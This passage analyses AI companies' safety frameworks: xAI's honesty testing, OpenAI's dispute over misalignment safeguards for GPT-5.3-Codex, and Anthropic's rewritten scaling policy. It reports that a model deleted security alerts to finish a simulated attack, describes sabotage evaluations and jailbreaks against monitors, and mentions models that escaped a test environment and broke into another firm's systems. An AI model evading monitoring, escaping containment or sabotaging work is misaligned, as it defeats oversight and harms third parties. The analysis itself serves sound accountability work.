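Another problem is that a company can tune a model to the test. The short instruction to answer truthfully more than halved Grok 4 Fast's dishonesty rate with reasoning. Users benefit if the instruction stays in the product, but it would do little to remove a hidden goal. A company that looks only at MASK can also miss a new weakness. Grok 4.20 scored better on it than Grok 4, and xAI thought the model might be more honest because it followed instructions better. xAI gave the same explanation for a worse result in a separate audit. When the system prompt encouraged misuse, Grok 4.20 cooperated in 32% of cases, compared with 16% for Grok 4.

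A week later, AI Lab Watch republished *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* on Substack with a note that xAI had not replied. xAI later partly answered the criticism with "MASK-Rectified", a version of the test that no longer counts a response as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. The change is sensible, since a model playing a zoo employee is not clearly trying to deceive anyone. But it also means that nobody can tell how much of the drop from 27% to 0.67% came from a more honest model rather than more lenient grading.

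### From limits to an overall judgement

xAI (2025) issued a new version of the framework on 30 December 2025 and stated that it complied with California's new law. The company adopted the law's definition of catastrophic risk, which starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Its August text had focused on more than 100 deaths or the same amount of damage. It also assigned staff to carry out periodic audits. Both numeric limits stayed, as did a plan to add more.

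xAI did not carry out the plan. In the version that took effect on 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) removed both limits and borrowed much of its terminology from the European Union's code of practice for AI models. xAI now decides whether each risk is acceptable by "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence", much as OpenAI does. The new text is better in some ways, since it requires a full risk assessment at least once a year, covers harmful manipulation, and allows for evidence from human attackers and from studies of how much a model helps people. But it refers to risk tiers without defining them, so an outsider can no longer compare a score with a limit.

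xAI released Grok 4.5 eight days later, on 8 July (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026), and published its model card on 14 July. In the card, xAI called the MASK result a release indicator "rather than a pass/fail result". xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* later reported that Grok 4.6 scored below the framework's "safety thresholds" for dangerous biology and chemistry knowledge. The June framework gives no figures for these thresholds. Grok 4.6 scored 67.4% on the virology test, about three times the average expert's score and more than four times the example limit in xAI's first draft.

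## OpenAI, February 2026: a dispute over what one clause required for GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity. Within five days the Midas Project, the watchdog group that had caught xAI missing its deadline, accused OpenAI of skipping safeguards that the High rating required. OpenAI answered that it had never meant to require them for a model like this one. Much of the dispute is about a few words in a table and which column they appear in.

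### A High rating without proof

Under version 2 of OpenAI's framework, a model is High in cybersecurity if it removes a bottleneck to large-scale attacks. It could do so by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to hit "high" in this area. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) was more tentative, stating that the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold.

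OpenAI had studied past cyberattacks that did severe harm and concluded that each demanded three skills. It used one test for each skill.

| Skill | Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting advanced flaws | Capture-the-flag puzzles: break into a prepared system and retrieve a hidden string | Passed at professional level | About the same |
| Consistency | CVE-Bench: exploit real flaws in web applications | 87% | 90% |
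| Running an attack from start to finish | Cyber Range: attack a simulated network | 8 of 15 scenarios | 12 of 15 scenarios |

GPT-5.2-Codex had missed the High rating because it was not consistent enough. On CVE-Bench, GPT-5.3-Codex scored only 3 percentage points higher. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap is about 3 attempts out of 102. GPT-5.3-Codex improved much more on the simulated networks.

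OpenAI considered passing all three tests necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, partly because nobody was defending the simulated networks. But it could no longer rule out a High rating, so it treated the model as High. The blogger thezvi praised this part of the decision in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*.

Because of the rating, OpenAI put safeguards in place against misuse by customers. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests, ran automated monitors over conversations, and required heavy users of the riskier functions to verify their identity. Hired attackers found six complete universal jailbreaks in 1,375 hours of work on the main monitor, and the UK AI Security Institute built one in about ten hours. The Safety Advisory Group still found that the safeguards together sufficiently minimised the risk. The Midas Project's complaint was about a different danger,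 that the model itself might act against OpenAI.

### The passages in dispute

Safeguards against misalignment are meant to stop a model that deceives its developers or works against them, for instance by sabotaging research while staff use it internally. OpenAI discusses these safeguards in several places in version 2.

The cybersecurity row of its main table has one column for risks and another for safeguards. In the safeguards column, OpenAI requires protections against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" of a High model. OpenAI mentions autonomy only in the risk column, where it warns about models that can get round sandboxes (isolated environments that limit what a program can reach) or monitoring. It writes that such models, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, could compromise its ability to track and mitigate every other risk.

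OpenAI also lists long-range autonomy as a separate research category, defined as the ability to act without human direction for a long enough sequence of steps to realise a High-level threat, such as a cyberattack. Next to the definition, OpenAI requires a misalignment safeguards report if a model is High or Critical "in any of the Tracked Categories".

Finally, OpenAI lists the claims a company could make in such a report to show that the risk is low enough. One is "Lack of Autonomous Capability", which OpenAI would support with tests of long-range autonomy.

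| Passage in version 2 | Support for the Midas Project's reading | Support for OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards column | The only stated condition is large-scale internal deployment | The heading calls the safeguards "risk-specific", so each may apply only where its risk exists |
| Risk column | The words explain a danger and do not limit a requirement | The only danger described from internal use also needs long-range autonomy |
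| Research category | A High rating in "any" category triggers the report | The column lists a "potential response" to autonomy, and may assume that the model has it |
| Claims in the report | Lack of autonomy is something to prove inside the report | None |

OpenAI's reading fits the requirement's purpose, because a model that can break out of a sandbox but loses track of its plan soon afterwards is unlikely to sabotage much. Whoever wrote the table may have assumed that readers would apply the condition in one column to the next column too.

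The list of claims is much harder to reconcile with that reading. If only models with long-range autonomy need the report, OpenAI could almost never use it to argue that a model lacks autonomy. On the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI writes a report on every High model that its staff use at scale, and the claim is useful because good evidence that the model cannot act alone may be enough to satisfy the requirement.

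Suppose 1,000 employees use a High model, and reliable tests show that the model cannot pursue a goal for more than an hour. Under either reading, OpenAI might need no further protection, though the Midas Project would expect a report with the test results. If no reliable test exists, the Midas Project would expect OpenAI to make another argument, such as that monitoring would block harmful actions before they happen. Under OpenAI's reading, the company could go ahead without such an argument as long as it judged that the model lacked autonomy.

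The entry on research categories is also a problem for the critics. OpenAI had treated models as High in biology since it released ChatGPT agent in July 2025. If a High rating in any category triggers the report, the report had been due for more than six months before GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had either overlooked its own rule during that time or never read the rule that way.

Long before the dispute, the review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed the prominence version 2 gave to misalignment during internal deployment. That fits the broader reading a little better, but it does not settle whether the safeguards depended on autonomy.

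OpenAI also could not easily have argued that its internal deployment was small. OpenAI used early versions of the model to improve training and to help deploy later versions, and its internal monitoring covered all staff use of Codex through standard tools.

### The complaint and OpenAI's reply

The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore California's new AI safety law, which requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The company said the group had misread the framework, but called the wording "ambiguous" and pointed to a note in the system card meant to clarify it.

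In that note, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording could give readers the impression that any internal deployment of a model rated High in cybersecurity required the safeguards. It said it meant to require them only when the model also had long-range autonomy, and it promised to make this more explicit in future versions of the framework.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, and thezvi came to the same conclusion. The Midas Project added that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before releasing the model. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law lets a company choose its own safety plan and change it when necessary.

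There was less disagreement about what OpenAI had in place. The company had begun monitoring its internal use of models five months earlier, but the monitoring was asynchronous, reviewing actions after the model had taken them. OpenAI conceded that monitoring of this kind gave too little protection to support a safeguards report on internal deployment. It thought the results suggested that the model had little tendency to misbehave, which is another claim that version 2 allows in a misalignment report. OpenAI therefore had the beginnings of a case under the stricter reading, but it argued that it did not need to make one.

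### How autonomous was the model?

OpenAI based its judgement on proxy tests and the opinions of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. It admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and no score at which a model would count as having it. Outsiders therefore can't tell what score would have changed its judgement. The only proxy it named was Terminal-Bench, which tests work done through a computer's command line. According to thezvi, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77.3% on version 2.0 of that test, up from 64% for GPT-5.2-Codex.

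Other results in the system card are mixed. The model solved none of the realistic, multi-stage scenarios set by Irregular, an outside security lab. On Irregular's other challenges, it often gave up or asked for hints despite instructions not to. These results are good reasons to doubt that it could have run a long operation alone.

But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model make progress on difficult cyber tasks for tens of hours. The model was still finding new results after processing 50 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. OpenAI wrote that the Cyber Range results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". In one scenario, the model triggered security alerts that stopped it from finishing. It found a key in a log file, used it to enter the alert system, deleted the alerts and completed the attack. This was not misalignment,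 because the model had been told to attempt the attack, but getting round monitoring is one of the abilities OpenAI worried about in the risk column.

The definitions make OpenAI's position harder to defend. Its example of long-range autonomy is a cyberattack that a model completes without human direction. A model can qualify as High in cybersecurity by automating such operations from start to finish, and OpenAI had written that it could not rule this out for GPT-5.3-Codex. The two abilities are not identical because a real operation may also involve deceiving people or avoiding defenders who are absent from a simulation. But they overlap so much that it is strange for OpenAI to be unsure whether the model could automate cyberattacks and still act as though it lacked long-range autonomy.

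OpenAI also placed the burden of proof differently for cybersecurity and autonomy. Uncertainty was enough for a High rating in cybersecurity, but for autonomy OpenAI wrote that it did not yet have evidence that the model possessed the ability, and it left the safeguards off. thezvi argued that even if OpenAI was right about the clause, it should have treated the model as autonomous until it could show otherwise. OpenAI could point out in reply that the text makes long-range autonomy only a research category, with no threshold for a model to reach. This means that a requirement for safeguards depended on an ability OpenAI had no settled way to measure, ten months after it had promised to work on measuring it.

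Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI models, ran tests relevant to the same question. It asked models to sabotage machine-learning work and scored their best efforts out of 1. GPT-5.3-Codex averaged 0.88, compared with 0.75 for GPT-5.2 and 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex. The tasks were short and Apollo had told the models to commit sabotage, so the scores are not evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex would sabotage OpenAI. Apollo found low rates of covert deception, but warned that the gains might reduce confidence in safety arguments that rest mainly on what a model is unable to do, as OpenAI's argument about autonomy did.

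### Did OpenAI interpret the framework or amend it?

Version 2 has a procedure for changing its text but no general procedure for settling what the text means. The Safety Advisory Group can decide whether the framework covers an ambiguous case, but nobody questioned that GPT-5.3-Codex was covered.

The clause can be read in two ways, and OpenAI interpreted it by choosing one. Its best argument is that it wrote the framework and knows what it intended. But it announced that intention on the day it released GPT-5.3-Codex, which lacked required safeguards under the other reading. A draft or minutes from April 2025 would have been stronger evidence, but OpenAI cited neither.

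OpenAI's note in effect amended the requirement by adding a condition where there had been none, for GPT-5.3-Codex and every later model. The Midas Project has the stronger case on the wording, mainly because OpenAI's reading leaves so little use for the claim about lack of autonomy. If The Midas Project's reading is right, OpenAI breached version 2 by using the model widely inside the company without the safeguards, even if the new condition is reasonable.

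The same leadership can approve a release and change the framework, so OpenAI could have openly added the condition before 5 February and still released the model on that date. But OpenAI staff had already been working with early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex. Unlike an interpretation, which also applies to the past, an amendment applies only from the day the company adopts it, so one made in February would not have excused any earlier use that the old text forbade. A change log would also have been easier to find than a note near the end of one model's system card.

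OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing the problem. Critics would have had much less evidence without the note and the admission about monitoring. A competitor that had promised less would also have had fewer commitments to breach. thezvi, who thought OpenAI had broken the law, worried that enforcement would punish the company for making good commitments and being honest about missing them.

### What happened afterwards

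The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws, but would not confirm or deny an investigation. Gallagher returned to the case in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project after 20 March, and mentioned no action by the state. She pointed out that no independent body exists to resolve such a dispute before a company releases its model.

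OpenAI had promised a clarification, but in August, six months after the note, it was still rewriting the Preparedness Framework. On 28 May, it had published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it designates as its framework under California's law. The middle cybersecurity tier in that document closely matches the old definition of High, but OpenAI attaches no specific safeguards to it. OpenAI promises "appropriate" measures and covers internal deployment only "in some cases", where a model might get round oversight. The disputed requirement therefore remains in the Preparedness Framework but has no counterpart in the new framework. OpenAI promised to publish any material change to the new framework within 30 days, with its reasons.

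The High rating soon became common. In March, OpenAI applied the corresponding safeguards to GPT-5.4 Thinking, its first general-purpose model to have them. It extended the rating to the faster Instant series in May (*GPT-5.5 Instant System Card*, 2026) and later to all three GPT-5.6 models. The system cards for GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5 also have sections on misalignment and internal deployment. The disputed clause, which had first mattered for one coding model, was now relevant to much of OpenAI's range, and the question of autonomy came up again with each new model.

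In July, two OpenAI models, one of them from the GPT-5.6 series, escaped a test environment and broke into another company's systems, reportedly working on their own for days. Johnston said the model responsible clearly had long-range autonomy and asked, "where are the safeguards now" (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*). If Johnston is right about the model's autonomy, even OpenAI's narrower reading of the clause would have required safeguards for it. The incident does not prove that OpenAI misjudged GPT-5.3-Codex in February, because it involved newer models.

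## Anthropic, February 2026: the commitment to pause is withdrawn

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a complete rewrite. For more than two years it had promised not to train or release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. It now promised to publish much more about the risks of its models, and to delay development only in two narrow situations. By November it had reached the new policy's threshold for automating AI research. That month it announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models, though it was no longer generally committed to pausing.

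### A threshold that became hard to rule out

Version 2.2 still contained the AI R&D-4 threshold, for models able to do a junior researcher's whole job. If a model reached it, Anthropic would have to write an affirmative case, an argument that it had dealt with the risks from misaligned models. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, was below the threshold, but said that ruling the threshold out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had given a similar warning about the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5.

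Part of the difficulty is that the threshold is hard to test. A model that fails short research tasks plainly cannot replace a researcher, but one that passes them might still be unable to choose a worthwhile problem or keep a project on course for weeks, which no quick test measures. The people best placed to judge are Anthropic employees who use the model in their own research.

When Anthropic launched Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. It therefore published one for Opus 4.6, without conceding that the model had crossed the threshold. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) had covered earlier models and concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of their misaligned actions contributing substantially to a later catastrophe. METR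 (2025) reviewed the pilot with access to the unredacted report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Claude Opus 4 was below its autonomy threshold.

METR also reviewed the Opus 4.6 report in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). METR found that Anthropic had generally presented the evidence clearly, but thought further analysis would help in places. Anthropic revised the report during the review, and METR (2026) assessed the new draft separately.

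Two weeks after the finding on Opus 4.6, Anthropic removed AI R&D-4 from the policy. The timing was similar in May 2025, when it narrowed its security standard eight days before a release. This time it had less to gain immediately, because it already had ASL-3 security and had written much of what an affirmative case would contain. But it no longer had to decide whether its next model had crossed a threshold that it could barely rule out for Opus 4.6.

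### Promises and recommendations

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) contains four thresholds. For each, the company describes what it plans to do itself and what it thinks every frontier developer should do.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation to the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Known types of chemical or biological weapon: significant help for people with basic technical training | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
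| Novel chemical or biological weapons: significant help towards harm far beyond that of COVID-19 | Extend protections of that strength to more uses, and advise policymakers | The same argument for well-resourced groups, which probably needs security near RAND's level 4 |
| High-stakes sabotage: models with enough access and ability to make a later catastrophe much more likely | Publish the models' abilities and tendencies, the monitoring and the risk | A strong argument that the models will not carry out such sabotage |
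| Automated research: two years of 2018–2024 AI progress in one | Pursue ambitious security research, log all critical AI development, test alignment and publish the findings | A strong argument covering users backed by leading states, malicious insiders and the models themselves |

The gap between what Anthropic recommends and what it promises to do itself is widest in the last row. It recommends that developers at this level limit even their own chief executives' ability to misuse a model. For its own part, it promises to keep comprehensive logs and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by insiders. This is useful but may detect misuse without stopping it. Anthropic says it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees" about the safety of AI this advanced.

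Anthropic sets out its nearer-term plans in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that it will grade itself on. The goals are not hard commitments, but the company will try not to weaken one merely because it can't meet it. One goal was to build, by January 2027, an internal method at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all its bug bounty participants combined. In *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), Anthropic reports that it met this goal in October, nearly three months early, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it had run from April to September. This is some evidence that the goals affect what the company works on, although Anthropic both defined success and judged whether it had succeeded.

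The other new requirement is a Risk Report every three to six months. Earlier reports on individual models mostly described their abilities and safeguards. A Risk Report must also estimate the risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. It covers all released models and any internal model that poses significantly greater risks, including every model Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report and decide whether to go ahead. If their decision depends heavily on the argument that competitors would impose similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it too.

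Anthropic also fixed a weakness in its complaints procedure. Employees can now report possible violations to an executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The officer still decides how to interpret the policy.

### External review under version 3.0

Anthropic must obtain an outside review only when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one at the automated research threshold, and has redactions so extensive that readers could not meaningfully assess its conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust can each decide that the redactions are that extensive.

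The first condition is circular. If Anthropic wrongly concludes that a model is below the threshold, the policy does not require anyone outside the company to check that conclusion.

Anthropic chooses the reviewer after consulting the board and the Trust. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and their managers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the reviewers and managers must have no close personal relationships with anyone at the company. Anthropic also rules out teams that depend entirely on work from Anthropic and similar companies. Within a week of sending the report to the board and the Trust, Anthropic gives the reviewer a copy with only legally necessary redactions and asks it to comment publicly within 30 days.

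The reviewer writes about the quality of the evidence and reasoning, any disagreements, ways to reduce the risk, and whether the public redactions were reasonable. Subject to confidentiality rules, Anthropic lets the reviewer publish criticism, including of how it handled the review. Anthropic doesn't have to change its decision in response.

### When Anthropic would still delay

In version 2.2, Anthropic described the policy as a "public commitment" not to train or release models that could cause a catastrophe unless the company had measures in place to keep the risks acceptable. An appendix to version 3.0 contains narrower promises that depend on competitors.

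| Situation | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for a dangerous model are not ready | Hold the model back until they are | May go ahead, with an explanation in a Risk Report |
| A competitor reaches a threshold with weaker safeguards | May lower its own safeguards, and presses the US government to act | No general duty to delay |
| Anthropic alone has, or is about to have, a highly capable model | Same as the first row | Delay until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk, or until it loses its lead |
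| Every competitor near that level has strong safeguards | Same as the first row | Delay until its own are as good, as far as it can tell |

Suppose Anthropic and two competitors, B and C, are all about to build highly capable models. B has excellent safeguards and C has almost none. The third row does not apply because Anthropic has no significant lead, and the fourth does not apply because one competitor, C, has weak safeguards, so neither promise to delay would bind Anthropic. It would have to make a significant effort to copy any of B's better measures that it could adopt at similar cost, but it would not have to wait until it had done so.

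The burden of proof has also moved. Under version 2.2, doubt about a model's abilities was a reason for more protection. The new promises apply only if Anthropic has "clear" or "strong" evidence about other companies' models and safeguards, so Anthropic is free to continue if it is unsure about them. Those companies keep much of this information secret.

### Does it help if one company stops?

Anthropic's main reason for the change is a collective action problem. If a careful developer stops and others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research on the best models. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic added that one company might not be able to build some of the safeguards for later levels on its own. RAND has described its highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state attackers,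 as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the later levels in a way that made compliance easy, but thought that would defeat the policy's purpose.

Anthropic had also expected thresholds to help persuade governments and competitors, because a company that reached one would have evidence of danger to show them. In practice, its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but such tests couldn't establish that the risk was high. Longer studies were no more conclusive, and stronger models were available by the time the studies finished. Meanwhile, the US government had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.

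Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, also argued that the old policy gave staff a strong reason to find that a model was just below a threshold, because declaring it crossed would force the company to stop. That argument is convincing, but it supports having someone else make the finding as much as it supports dropping the requirement to stop. Anthropic partly agrees, writing in version 3.0 that the best arrangement would probably have third parties decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate.

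Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, accept that the collective action problem is real. But they point out that a pause can do more than reduce one company's risk. Because the company gives something up by pausing, a pause is a credible sign that it believes its own warnings, and it might have pushed others to act. A Risk Report in which the company calls the risk unacceptable but defends a release anyway would not have the same effect. Williams and Freund were less worried than other critics, partly because they had never thought Anthropic likely to pause.

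Anthropic's case also depends on how much it would lose by falling behind. In November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a company can best set an example for others when it is ahead, but that being ahead also speeds up the field. He conceded in a footnote that a company in second place can still set an example. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz highlighted this concession in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), and argued that Anthropic's idea of good practice was in any case far from good enough to justify racing. If second place is good enough, Anthropic would lose less from a temporary pause than it suggested in February.

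### Was the promise unconditional?

Karnofsky acknowledged that Anthropic was responsible for how easily people had got the impression that it had bound itself to pause. But he had always expected a new kind of policy to change fundamentally, and he noted that his earlier writing had discussed exceptions in case competitors were careless. Critics replied that Anthropic employees had repeatedly presented the policy to them as binding, and that people had chosen careers partly because of it. They argued that a company that can rewrite a promise whenever keeping it becomes burdensome has not promised anything. Karnofsky thought there was probably some truth in the complaint but had seen few specific examples of who had promised what.

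The earlier texts support each side on a different point. Anthropic reserved the right to revise the policy and set out a procedure for doing so. The policy also included an exception about competitors, but Williams and Freund show that version 1.0 limited it to an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2.0 widened it to any developer that had passed, or would soon pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

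Anthropic did not use that exception, and it withdrew the commitment before the exception would have applied. It wrote in version 3.0 that the situation it feared, in which one company pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, "has not yet arisen".

The critics' best evidence is Anthropic's own description of the old policy. In the introduction to version 3.0, Anthropic writes that it had promised to make its own models acceptably safe "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". That description omits the exception, but it matches how the critics had understood the promise. Anthropic can fairly say that it was free to change the policy, but it is much harder to argue that the old promise had always depended on competitors.

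Anthropic revised its policy, and there is no public sign that it broke its own rules in doing so, except perhaps the rule on notice. It had promised to publish changes before they took effect, but it published version 3.0 on the day it took effect. The new policy allows same-day publication. The changelog describes version 3.0 only as a comprehensive rewrite and refers readers to the announcement, which does not contain the word "pause". Karnofsky was more direct, calling the move away from implied unilateral commitments to pause the biggest change in the new version.

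### What the policy lost and gained

Williams and Freund regard the change as a shift in the starting point. Anthropic used to begin with strong future safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not follow. It now begins with weaker ones and strengthens them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. It kept its existing protections, but security near RAND's level 4 is now only a recommendation. It also dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from its list of risks without explaining why.

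They worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments and leave out the new reports. Anthropic could also have made some promises regardless of what its competitors do without falling far behind them, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it releases a model above a certain level.

Williams and Freund do value the Risk Reports, especially their coverage of models that only employees use. They know of no other developer that explains its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. They also prefer that Anthropic withdrew the commitment openly, given the two alternatives they see, which were to pause and fall behind or to keep the commitment and invoke the exception. Invoking the exception would have tempted Anthropic to play down how much risk it was adding. Anthropic still faces that temptation under version 3.0, because it can justify a release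 by comparing itself with its competitors, but it must now also state the absolute risk and get approval from the board and the Trust.

Their view became more favourable as they studied the text. They concluded that whether the change does more good than harm would depend on how Anthropic used the new policy and how other companies reacted.

### Four more versions in five months

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
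|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clarified the automated research threshold; stated that Anthropic may pause in other circumstances |
| 3.2 | 29 April | Let the Trust request an external review, and required its approval of the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May | Reworded the threshold for novel weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July | Revised the research threshold again; required Anthropic to disclose each redaction; reduced the number of employees who must receive the full Risk Report |

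The change in version 3.2 partly fixes the circular rule on external review, because the Trust can now request a review even if Anthropic believes its models are below the threshold. Version 3.4 weakened an internal check. Anthropic had promised to give unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance, and had argued that those staff could object if the public version hid too much. It now has to give the unredacted reports to at least 200 employees, and the rest receive a lightly redacted copy. Anthropic said it made the change because some of the material is very sensitive and the company is growing.

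In version 3.0, Anthropic defined the research threshold as the ability to compress two years of progress into one. Some readers took this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, so Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it meant doubling the pace of progress. These can be very different, since a researcher who writes code twice as fast may still have to wait as long for computing time.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives two ways to reach the threshold. The first is that models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that the company observes or expects a doubling of the pace of AI progress, automation is plausibly a substantial cause, and progress seems likely to accelerate further. The doubling is measured against the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed significantly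 to the research. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithms each normally improve threefold a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling that pace would fit two years of progress into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

Version 3.4 also covers the case where AI only offsets a slowdown. Suppose progress without AI tools would have fallen to threefold a year, and the tools bring it back to ninefold. The tools have doubled the pace, since two years of threefold progress also make ninefold (3 × 3 = 9), but overall progress is no faster than before. Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, because it wants to detect AI development that keeps accelerating itself. That is a sensible aim, but it means AI could account for half of the company's progress without crossing the threshold.

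The new wording of the weapons threshold had a more immediate effect. A model used to reach the threshold for novel weapons if it could "significantly help" a capable group make weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes. It must now "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts, though the weapon need only threaten harm on the scale of COVID-19. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic reported in August that its models might give relevant groups significant help but did not meet the new threshold. They might have met the old one, depending on how destructive the weapons were. Anthropic said the revision better matched the threat it was concerned about.

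### What the Risk Reports revealed

Anthropic published its first *Risk Report* (2026) alongside version 3.0. The report argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 or the company's weaker models automating research. METR examined that part with access to non-public material, and its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support the claim. This does not mean that METR thought the risk was high. On the page introducing its original and updated reviews, METR (2026) wrote that it expected Anthropic to change the public report.

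The second report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August, is 186 pages long and covers the company's models as of 15 July. Anthropic published it 30 days later, on 14 August, the longest gap that version 3.4 allows. In it, Claude reviews the assessment of whether Anthropic's models are misaligned. Claude's review may catch mistakes in the argument, but it adds little assurance that Claude itself is trustworthy.

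The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It also raised its estimate of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons, after finding that some filters had been missing for eleven months. The Next Web reported that the missing filters affected 133 million conversations with contractors.

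This may have been a breach. Anthropic had activated ASL-3 protections in May 2025 and promised in version 3.0 to maintain them, and the filters are a central part of those protections. But since version 2.0 it had allowed access controls and monitoring to replace the filters for internal use and for sufficiently trusted users. Whether this was a breach therefore depends largely on whether the contractors qualified as trusted and what other controls applied to them. The new reporting rules, which require Anthropic to disclose noteworthy lapses in its safeguards, worked as intended here.

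Zvi Mowshowitz had doubted that Risk Reports would be worth much. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), he wrote that he had been wrong, because Anthropic had revealed many things it could have withheld, some of them alarming. His judgement assumed that Anthropic had not withheld the worst.

Anthropic found that it had not reached the threshold for automated research. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into the company's main products and systems. Anthropic believed that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not twice as fast. The models already scored too high on its clearest tests for those tests to measure further gains.

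METR partly disagreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November after Anthropic gave it a private version of the report and extensive internal data. METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, which it described as an early warning. If they had, the August report covered highly capable models, and Anthropic would have needed an outside review if the redactions were extensive enough. On Anthropic's own finding, the policy did not require one, and according to The Next Web, the Trust had not asked for one either. METR's check therefore depended on Anthropic's willingness to give it access.

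### November: the threshold and a pause

Five days after METR's review, Anthropic told prospective investors in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold. The company based this determination on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" (quoted in Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). An earlier amendment had warned that it might soon meet the threshold. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before the new amendment, Anthropic wrote that this model had not met the threshold, though the company was uncertain.

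Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. Version 3.4 allows for this by counting progress that Anthropic expects as well as progress it observes. But the rules on external review and delay apply to highly capable *models*. Anthropic could read them as not yet applying, since it had said its newest released model was below the threshold. A critic could answer that a threshold the company has met should have consequences. By mid-February 2027, when the next Risk Report is due, Anthropic will have to decide whether the report covers a highly capable model.

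Amodei had already called in September for slower progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he dated the change in AI's speed to roughly that summer, which fits METR's view of the July models somewhat better than it fits Anthropic's August finding.

On 30 November Amodei went further. In *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Eadicicco (2026) reported that the company had paused general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) reported that it had delayed training too. Amodei still considered it infeasible and undesirable to stop AI development altogether, but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

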